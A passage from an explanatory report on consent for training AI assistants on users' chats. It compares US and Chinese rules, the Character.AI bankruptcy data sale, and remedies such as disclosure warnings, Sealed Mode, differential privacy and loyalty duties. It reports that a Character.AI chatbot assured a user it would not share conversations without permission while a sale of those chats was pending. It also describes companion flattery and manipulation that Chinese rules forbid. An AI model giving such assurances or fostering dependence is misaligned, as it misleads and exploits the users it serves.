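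The order also includes questions about whether protective settings were opt-in or opt-out and how many people opted in. The answers could show how far defaults determine users' choices, which outsiders have had to estimate from surveys and experiments. But the order defines these settings as ones meant to reduce harm, so a company might leave out the setting that controls whether user data is used to train its models.

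FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that a report would probably appear in 2027, which is quick because such studies usually take about five years. He preferred to understand the industry first, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." Three months later, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the agency was investigating several AI companies, so it may no longer be waiting for the report.

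### King's proposals to Congress

On 18 November 2025, Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who led the comparison of six developers' privacy policies, testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. King recommended that companies stop training on users' chats by default and that Congress require them to remove personal information from any chats they use. King also recommended that companies exclude entire conversations about sensitive subjects, such as health, by default. King warned that developers would consider putting ads in chats, and OpenAI began testing them less than three months later.

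According to Scripps News, the psychiatrist John Torous told the same hearing that companies should get people's explicit informed consent before using their mental health stories in training, "not a checkbox buried in the terms and conditions". A better request would help people who read it and are free to refuse, but leaving health conversations out of training would also protect those who never notice the request or who depend on the assistant too much to risk saying no.

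King's proposal might make models worse at answering health questions, because they would learn from fewer real ones. Companies would also have to recognize health conversations reliably. Some patients would gladly share theirs, and a default they could change would let them.

### Character.AI's chats in bankruptcy

Under a notice-based approach, users depend on a company to keep its promises, and a bankrupt company has a strong reason to sell whatever it can. The companion service Character.AI went into bankruptcy in 2026 with years of intimate conversations among its assets. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" about whether the company could sell those conversations. When someone asked a chatbot on the service whether it would share their conversations,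 it replied, "Not without your explicit permission".

American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's privacy policy, and the court can appoint a privacy ombudsman to review a proposed sale and advise it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reported on 2 December that the court had ordered such a review. An anonymous bidder had offered $10 million for the platform and nearly all its private data, including the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, which works out to less than 50 cents an account. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale.

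The states had earlier asked for nine conditions on the use of the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, points out that the company's 48-page standard sale contract contained none of them. The court could still impose them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should first establish whether the company had a right to the data it used to build its models.

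The heaviest users probably have the most to lose, and customers typically spent two hours a day on the service. Someone who believed the chatbot's promise had agreed to something quite different from a sale. A court can protect these users only because lawyers and officials intervened on their behalf.

### Which services China's Interim Measures cover

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, has no equivalent of legitimate interest. A company that wants to train on personal information will usually need consent. For sensitive information, it needs separate consent, given for that one use and not bundled with general terms. In *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (王, 2022), the legal scholar Wang Liming sums up the rule for sensitive information as "specific purpose plus separate consent". The law also forbids companies from denying a service to people who refuse consent, unless the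 service needs the data.

On 10 April 2026, five government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China adopted the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuous emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

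An assistant that answers the woman's question about her fingers would probably be exempt. If she also talked to it every night about her fears and it responded as a caring friend, the exemption would be less clear, because it depends on what a service does, not what its provider calls it. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes the Measures for defining their main concepts poorly.

Assistants outside the Measures are still subject to the general privacy law and to 2023 rules on generative AI. Under a 2024 technical standard for generative AI services, providers should give users a way to keep what they type from being used for training, such as a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. Because this is an opt-out, an ordinary Chinese assistant may give users much the same choice as an American one.

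### Which data need separate consent

The draft Measures required separate consent for more data than the final text does. Article 15 of the draft, from the Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), required it for training on users' interaction data and on their sensitive personal information. Article 16 of the final text, translated in full into Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires it only for interaction data that are sensitive personal information. Latham & Watkins read the final text the same way. English summaries of the draft, such as Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), are therefore out of date on this point.

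| Data and use | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on sensitive interaction data | Separate consent | Separate consent |
| Training on other interaction data | Separate consent | No separate consent; general privacy law applies |
| Giving interaction data to a third party | Explicit consent | Explicit consent |
| Past conversations | Users can delete them | Users can copy and delete them |

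Other laws can create exceptions to the consent requirements. Providers also need a parent's or guardian's consent to process any personal information of a child under 14.

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that she likes detective novels and takes medicine for epilepsy. The provider needs separate consent to train on the information about her medicine, but not on her taste in novels. If she mentions both in one conversation, the provider has to separate them, leave out the whole conversation, or ask for her consent. A cautious provider might ask every user for separate consent, as the draft would have required. A provider that trusts its filter to catch sensitive information could train on most conversations under its general terms.

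The new right to copy conversations may be as useful to a dependent user as the consent rule, because she could take her history to another service, which would make leaving easier. A provider in Character.AI's position would need either users' explicit consent or permission under another law before it could pass their conversations to a buyer.

### What the Measures do about dependence

Chinese regulators cited emotional dependence as one reason for acting, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). Providers may not flatter users to a degree that makes them dependent and harms their real relationships, or make dependence a goal of the service. They must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI, remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let users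 leave without trying to keep them talking.

Two of the prohibitions also concern disclosure and consent. Services may not generate content that coaxes or tricks people into revealing private information, or use psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights. An AI companion that acted hurt when a user refused to share her chats could break the rule against manipulation.

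But the Measures do not change the consent requirement for someone who has become dependent. When a provider notices signs of dependence, it has to show the user a reminder, but it does not have to stop training on her conversations or check whether she still agrees. Noticing the signs may also require the provider to analyze her conversations more closely. The final text omits the draft's express instruction to assess users' emotions and dependence, but providers must still act on what they find.

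The special protections are for minors and older people, so a lonely 40-year-old gets only the general ones. Dong and Wang propose also considering people's mental state. Mental state would fit the problem better than age does, but providers would need still more sensitive information to apply it.

### Enforcement and evidence of compliance

Regulators punishing a violation of the Measures must first apply any penalty in other laws, and the general privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. The Measures' own fines are small for a large company. A provider that refuses to correct a violation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service.

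Providers must submit a safety assessment to provincial regulators before launching a service and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover training data, and app stores must check that providers have completed it. This gives officials a chance to find problems before any user complains. However, the reports are not public. The Measures have been in force for less than five months, and nobody appears to have published a check of whether companion services now ask for separate consent.

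| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Default for training | Usually allowed until the user opts out; some states require consent for health data | Separate consent for sensitive data; an opt-out may be enough for the rest |
| Who has to act | Usually the user | The provider, for sensitive data |
| Enforcement | FTC and state officials, mostly after the fact; lawsuits in some states | Assessments before launch, then orders and fines |
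| Dependence | Possibly relevant to unfairness; otherwise mostly rules for minors | Providers may not encourage it and must respond to it, but consent rules stay the same |

In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares laws in New York and California with the Chinese draft. Xin describes the American approach as letting people choose their own relationships with AI, except in extreme cases such as suicide, and the Chinese approach as recognizing that users are vulnerable. This contrast fits the rules on companions better than the rules on training data. Washington's health law protects an adult who does nothing, while China's final text dropped that protection for ordinary conversations. China's approach also gives the state considerable power over what people can discuss, since the same Measures ban content that violates "core socialist values".

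### The case for each default

Opt-out rules save people from answering a question that many do not care about. They also give a company more conversations from a wider range of users, which could improve its models.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people are left with a default they would not have chosen. Suppose that of 100 users, 20 object to training and 80 do not mind, and that only a quarter of each group ever changes a setting. Under opt-out, the company trains on the chats of all 80 willing people and 15 objectors. Under opt-in, it trains on the chats of 20 willing people and no objectors, and loses the chats of the other 60 willing people. On a simple sum of these effects, opt-in is better if training on an objector's chats does more than four times as much harm as losing a willing person's chats. This is more plausible for a conversation about illness than for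 a recipe request.

The main argument for opt-in, which does not rely on this sum, is that none of the 95 people whose chats the company uses under opt-out has authorized training merely by leaving a switch alone. The 20 who opt in have at least done something to allow it. A company should not call the result of opt-out consent, though it could still defend opt-out as a fair way to share the burden of improving a model.

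Opt-in does not guarantee understanding either. A separate prompt asks about training on its own, but a user can dismiss it as quickly as a cookie banner, especially if she has opened the app because her hand has gone numb again. A company could also keep asking until she gives in. California makes companies wait 12 months before asking someone who has opted out of the sale of her data to reconsider. China's Measures set no such interval for training, so a companion service could ask users every time they opened it, and those who depended on it would see the request most often.

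## Ways to improve consent or rely on it less

Asking people for consent more often does little good if they do not understand the request or cannot realistically refuse it. Some proposed remedies would give users a better choice, for example by warning them before they disclose something or letting them refuse individual uses of their data. Others would limit what a company may do with conversations, regardless of what users agree to.

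### Warnings at the moment of disclosure

Most people who see a privacy policy see it long before they type anything sensitive. A warning could instead appear when the woman with the numb fingers presses "send", while she can still change her message. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tried this with ten computer science students at an American university.

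They built an imitation of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4o. When a message contained a name, email address, phone number, physical address, date of birth or social security number, a panel opened beside the chat before the message left the student's browser. The student could replace the detail with a label or a fake detail, make some kinds of detail more general, or send the message unchanged. The panel also had buttons for ChatGPT's own training and memory settings.

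Each student completed one session without the panel and another with it one to four days later. They summarized emails, sorted customer complaints, searched contracts and drafted messages, using material in which the researchers had planted personal details. The researchers encouraged them to treat the material as real and told them only afterwards that the study was about privacy. But the students had answered survey questions about protecting sensitive information in chatbots at least a week before the sessions, so the subject was not new to them.

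Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about protecting the details, and nobody touched the settings. With it, nine students used the chatbot for the main tasks. Three of them masked every detail the panel flagged, five masked some, and one sent everything unchanged. Four began removing details by hand before sending. Eight students looked at the two settings, and five changed at least one.

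The students also started to consider whether the chatbot needed a detail, how sensitive it was, whose it was and how much work hiding it would take. One went back to the task description before deciding that dates of birth did not matter. Some of their reasoning was doubtful, such as the assumption that sharing only part of someone's information is safe. A model can often combine scattered details.

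The researchers designed the panel not to flag health and financial information, so that they could see whether students would protect it unprompted. Only one did. Four others noticed such details, or realized there might be more, but did nothing about them. The same panel would have flagged the woman's name but not the details about her fingers or her medicine, which could leave her thinking the rest was safe to send.

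The wording of a setting can also undo the effect of a warning. One student said "I would opt out of this" on first seeing the training option, but left training on after reading a description modeled on ChatGPT's. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues point out that the description stresses the benefits of taking part and does not immediately mention any risk.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* studied only ten young specialists, so it can show how people use such a panel but not how many would. Practice may explain part of the change because the session with the panel always came second, although the researchers alternated the two sets of tasks. The details planted in the tasks were also not the participants' own. In a follow-up survey at least a week later, all ten could describe ways of masking individual details, up from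 three beforehand, but only one mentioned opting out of training, down from two. The panel seems to have taught participants to edit their messages, but not to control what a company does with them.

A larger experiment supports the idea that people need to see which words are risky. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not edit their answers, a second could edit them freely at the end, and a third could edit them with help from an AI system that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements. The third group removed 41.2% of the identifying details. In the second group, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6% because some people added information while editing. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly.

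The two editing groups felt equally in control of their privacy, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of whether a tool protects her. But these were research interviews that people edited afterwards, while an assistant company receives each message as soon as the user sends it. An assistant would have to offer its suggestions before the user sends the message, preferably using software on her own device.

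Warnings inform people, help them understand what they are consenting to, and let them disclose less. But warnings take time, and people may learn to dismiss them. They work best for details that aren't needed for the answer. The woman can hide her surname without making the answer worse, but she still has to name the medicine that might explain her symptoms, even with a warning or a rewriting tool such as Attribution Shield.

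### Separate controls, renewal and private modes

Separate controls for chat history and training make consent more specific. With them, a Gemini user could refuse training and still save new chats. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* treats the loss of saved history as a drawback to weigh before changing Google's settings. Christakis argues that companies should remove this drawback by separating the controls for history, storage time and training, and should ensure that rating an answer never overrides an opt-out.

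Separate controls would also make consent more voluntary, because a user could refuse training without losing her history. They would, however, make the settings page longer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, found that the controls assistants already offer are often ambiguous, and adding many more ambiguous ones would make the problem worse. Three clear controls, for history, memory and training, would cover most of what users need to decide.

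As assistants connect to more services, it becomes harder to decide how to word the switches. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* reports two surveys, in which 486 participants responded to short imagined situations, and follow-up interviews with 16 people. It compares assistants that connect to the same company's services, as Gemini does with Gmail, with assistants that connect to other companies' services. Participants sometimes placed more trust in connections to other companies' services when the assistant used their data for personalization. But when data went to outsiders, they felt more in control with connections to the same company's services.

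People can trust a company to behave well without being able to stop it from behaving badly, which may explain the pattern the researchers call paradoxical. The surveys recorded how much control people felt they had in imagined situations, so they do not show which arrangement actually gives people more control. They suggest that a single switch labeled "connected services" would combine two questions that people answer differently. A clearer request would separate personalization from sharing and name the recipient of the data.

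Periodic renewal mainly helps keep consent revocable. A company could ask users once a year, and whenever it adds a new use for their data, whether they still allow training. If permission lapses when a user does not answer, renewal protects people who have forgotten they gave it, but if permission continues, the request is only a reminder. Nobody appears to have published a test of renewal in an AI assistant. Fatigue is a concern, because people can tolerate three requests a year from one company but would soon answer automatically if every app on their phone sent as many.

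Private modes, such as temporary chats, suit one-off questions but are most inconvenient for the people who depend most on continuity. Someone who tracks her symptoms from month to month, for example, would have to explain everything again each time. In the notice-panel study, seven of the ten students gave reasons for keeping memory on, such as better answers and less retyping, even though the imitation ChatGPT remembered only the last seven messages.

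### How Sealed Mode would work

Christakis proposes a stronger kind of private conversation called Sealed Mode, which would keep continuity but prevent most other uses of the data. The woman would open a separate part of the assistant labeled "Health & Wellbeing". Before she typed anything, the screen would show what the company stores there, for how long, and who can see it.

She would then describe her numb fingers. The assistant would answer health questions and decline or redirect unrelated requests, so that people could not use the mode to hide other activities. Automated checks would look only for a few serious dangers, such as an imminent threat of self-harm. If a check found a possible danger, a person could read the conversation under written criteria, and the company would log that access. Staff could not pick her conversation for a routine quality check.

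If she agreed, the assistant would also keep a health profile with her age, conditions, medicines and allergies. She could read or delete it at any time, and the assistant could use it only inside Sealed Mode. The company would not train on these conversations, show advertisements beside them or use them to choose advertisements elsewhere. It would delete them quickly by default. Outsiders would periodically review who had gained access.

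This design makes consent more specific, because the woman agrees to a narrow set of uses that she can recognize. She also has less need to understand training, because these conversations aren't used for it. However, Christakis allows narrow safety exceptions, which the opening screen would have to explain. If someone with suicidal thoughts believed that "sealed" meant nobody could ever read her words, she would not have consented to those exceptions.

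Ordinary chats would be less personalized because the profile would stay inside Sealed Mode. A chat about keyboards, for example, would not take her numb hand into account unless she mentioned it again. Many people would accept that, but her worries about her job and her symptoms come up in the same conversations, and a strict topic limit would split those conversations.

Sealed Mode also protects only people who enter it. It would not protect a user who mentions a symptom halfway through a chat about work, though the assistant could offer to move the conversation. A company could go further and exclude health conversations from training everywhere, as King recommended to Congress.

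No company appears to have tested the full design, and Christakis acknowledges that parts of it could make an assistant slower, more expensive or less capable. The design would help people who cannot pay for privacy only if it were free. But a company might prefer to charge for it, since Zou found that Americans put considerable value on avoiding human review.

### Technical limits on what a company can see

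A written promise depends on the company's staff keeping it, whereas technical limits can make some breaches difficult even for insiders. The strictest limit is to run the model on the user's device, so that the conversation never reaches the company. When a question needs a larger model, a small one on the device could still remove unnecessary details before the message is sent.

Confidential computing lets a company run a large model on its servers without its staff being able to read users' messages. The server's processor keeps the running program in an encrypted part of memory that the machine's operator cannot inspect. Before sending a message, the user's device checks evidence that the server is running the approved software, then encrypts the message so that only that program can open it.

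According to Christakis, Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It stores nothing after processing a request, and independent researchers can examine its software. In 2025, Meta introduced one for AI features in WhatsApp. These systems show that the approach works for consumer products at scale, but they do not yet show that it works for the longest conversations with the most capable models.

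Confidential computing restricts who can look at the data, but the approved program could still build an advertising profile, so someone independent has to check what the program does. The method also makes it harder for a company to investigate misuse, because its staff cannot simply open a suspicious conversation.

Another technique, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can influence a trained model. The developer limits the effect of each contribution and adds random noise during training. In the standard definition, a training procedure *M* has privacy level ε if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results *S*,

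P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the finished model will lead someone to a particular conclusion about the woman if she keeps her chats out of training. With ε = 0.1, the chance if she takes part is at most 2% × 1.105, or about 2.2%. With ε = 5, the multiplier is about 148, which puts the limit above 100% and gives her no useful protection. Users therefore can't judge how much protection a company's differential privacy guarantees unless the company states ε.

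A differential privacy guarantee must specify what counts as one person's data. If a guarantee of ε = 0.1 covers each conversation separately, the combined guarantee for a user with 50 conversations can weaken to ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5, so heavy users would have the least protection. A guarantee that covers everything a user has ever typed avoids this problem, but it needs more noise, which can make the model less accurate, particularly about rare conditions and less common languages.

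### Judging the use instead of the click

Someone has to decide which uses technical limits should prevent. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to do this without asking whether each person clicked "agree". It describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the terms of the transfer. A flow respects privacy if all five fit the norms of the setting. Consent is only one possible term; others include a doctor's duty of secrecy and a legal duty to report certain diseases.

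When the woman sends her symptoms to get advice, the flow of information is much like that between a patient and a clinic. If the company later uses the same symptoms to choose an advertisement, the recipient and the terms have changed. If she mentions her sister's multiple sclerosis, the information is also about a different person. The theory's main advantage over consent is that it gives grounds to object on the sister's behalf, even though nobody asked her anything.

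For Nissenbaum, a data flow that breaks existing norms can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. Training a model on users' conversations to recognize dangerous drug interactions might meet this test, since it serves health. Using the same conversations to sell supplements to frightened people would be much harder to defend.

People do not agree on which setting an assistant belongs to, and it can resemble a clinic, a search engine and a diary within ten minutes. Surveys do not settle the matter. Monteiro and colleagues found that the recipient of the data made a difference to participants, but *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found that it did not. People may also come to expect training on chats if every company does it for ten years, and a rule based only on expectations would then permit it. Regulators would do better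 to start from the purposes of the setting and apply health care standards to health questions wherever people ask them.

### Duties of loyalty

Some people who hold others' secrets, such as lawyers and trustees, are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put their clients' interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". On the University of Oxford (2020) law faculty's blog, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty that would require companies to act in the best interests of the people who expose their data to them, to the extent of that exposure.

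The last condition suits people who depend on an assistant. A company that holds a year-long record of someone's symptoms and fears would owe her more than one that had answered a single question about a recipe. The duty would give her some of the protection patients have against doctors exploiting their dependence, though it would not make her consent any more informed or voluntary.

Critics object that a duty to act in people's "best interests" is too vague to obey. Richards, Hartzog and Francis respond with a model statute that adds specific duties to the general one (*A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*). In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards propose specific rules for five activities: collecting data, personalizing, controlling others' access to people, influencing them, and mediating between them. For an assistant, a rule on influence could forbid a company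 from raising its price when its software detects that a user is lonely. The company could follow that rule without working out what is best for everyone.

It is less clear how the general duty of loyalty applies to training. A reasonable user might benefit from a better model and lose almost nothing by contributing an ordinary message, so training on that message need not be disloyal. Training on her account of a mental breakdown might be disloyal, especially if the company had enough data from volunteers. Lawmakers who want to settle this would have to specify in the statute when training is allowed.

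Critics also argue that corporate law requires firms to put shareholders before consumers, and that large technology companies are too self-interested for loyalty to be practical, according to Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. The legal argument is weak because companies pursue profit within the law, and a duty to users would be another law to obey. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* reports Richards and Hartzog's reply that a company can balance its loyalties by serving the interests of a reasonable user rather than those of each individual.

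The practical part is harder to answer because a company that earns money from advertising would constantly be tempted to conclude that personalized advertising is in its users' interests, and outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. A duty of loyalty therefore needs specific prohibitions, access to company records and penalties large enough to deter breaches. All of these cost money, which would burden small companies most.

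### Murky consent

Solove would keep consent but give it less power. In a summary on the blog of TeachPrivacy, Solove's training company, the law professor argues that most privacy consent lies between a real yes and a no, and calls it "murky consent". Murky consent would give a company only a limited license to use data, subject to four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, respect reasonable expectations, be loyal, and avoid unreasonable risk.

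Suppose the woman accepts a screen that mentions training, advertising and sale to "partners". The first duty would forbid the company from tricking her into accepting, and would require a stronger method of getting consent for health data than for recipes. The second could rule out advertising based on her symptoms if people would not expect it, even though the screen mentioned it. The duty of loyalty would apply to any uses that remained. The last duty would stop the company from selling her identifiable transcripts to an insurer, however clearly it had asked.

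This approach is meant to reduce the harm when consent fails the tests of understanding and voluntariness, as it often will. Solove also worries that stricter consent procedures can backfire, because a recorded yes makes companies feel entitled to do more. That is a fair criticism of cookie banners that people click to get rid of, but it is less persuasive against a setting that allows training on user data if the setting is off by default and can be left off without penalty, since most people would probably never turn it on. Elvy (2024), in an invited reply to Solove, discusses the limits of consent but also looks for ways to make it more meaningful, which is compatible with reducing the harm when it fails.

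Murky consent would let a court cancel an agreement that an adult had made, so one might object that it is paternalistic. Solove answers that the law already draws such lines, since shoppers may buy unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food. The comparison works for sales of data to insurers but less well for research, because some patients would knowingly accept a considerable risk to help others. A fair rule would let those patients consent through a separate process, with a full explanation, time to think and no reward for agreeing.

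### Remedies for a user who cannot afford to leave

Suppose the company wants to use the woman's conversations for something she dislikes. She can refuse and stay, losing whatever the company takes away from people who refuse (F), or she can leave for a rival that does not use conversations this way and lose what leaving costs her (L). If H is the harm she expects from the new use, she will refuse in one way or the other only when

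H > the smaller of F and L.

Suppose a user would be 10 points worse off if she refused to disclose her data, because she would lose her saved history, and 15 points worse off if she left the service. She expects disclosure to make her 3 points worse off, so she agrees. The company then writes an excellent notice, and she realizes that the harm is 6. She still agrees, because 6 is less than 10. The notice has made her better informed and probably less happy, but refusing would still leave her 10 points worse off.

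Portability, the ability to take her data to another service, lowers L, which is what she loses by leaving. If L falls to 4, she leaves. Unconditional service, under which refusing changes neither the features nor the price, reduces F to zero, so she refuses and stays. Good notices then become much more useful, because a user who loses nothing by refusing only has to learn that she would want to refuse.

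Notices can still help a dependent user indirectly. If enough other people read them and leave, the company may improve its terms for everyone. This protection is unreliable, because a company that can tell which users are able to leave could offer better terms only to them.

For portability to work, an export has to include the conversations and the assistant's memory in a form that rivals can use, and the user should be able to leave parts out. The GDPR gives people a right to receive, in a common format, the data they have provided, but it does not clearly cover what a company has inferred about them. Exports also create a security risk, because a thief who gets into an account could take years of conversations at once. Portability does not help if every rival has the same terms, and it cannot transfer the manner of an assistant that someone has become attached to.

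Unconditional service avoids these problems because the user does not have to switch services. A company cannot remember a user's symptoms without storing them, so the rule should cover only uses that the service does not need, such as training and personalized advertising. The company loses some revenue when users refuse these uses. If a free user brings in $2.00 a month with personalized advertisements and $1.50 without, and 40% of users refuse personalization, the average loss is 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.20 per user per month. The company might recover it by lowering the message limit, which would make the service worse for everyone rather than only for those who refuse.

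| Remedy | Does it make refusing cheaper? | Does it limit the company if she agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before sending | No | No |
| Separate controls | Yes, if refusing one use leaves the others alone | No |
| Periodic renewal | No, though her permission may lapse if she does nothing | No |
| Private mode | Only for conversations that need no history | No |
| Sealed Mode | Yes, for health conversations, if it is free | Yes |
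| Loyalty duties and murky consent | Not directly | Yes, if someone enforces them |
| Portability | Yes, if a rival has better terms | No |
| Unconditional service | Yes | No |

Someone who agrees out of attachment to an assistant needs different protection from someone who agrees so that she can keep her history. A lonely user who feels that refusing would let a friend down may agree even when the notice is clear and refusing carries no penalty. Data portability will not help her either, because she does not want to leave. Limits that apply after she consents, such as a ban on using her most intimate conversations to sell her things, protect her better.
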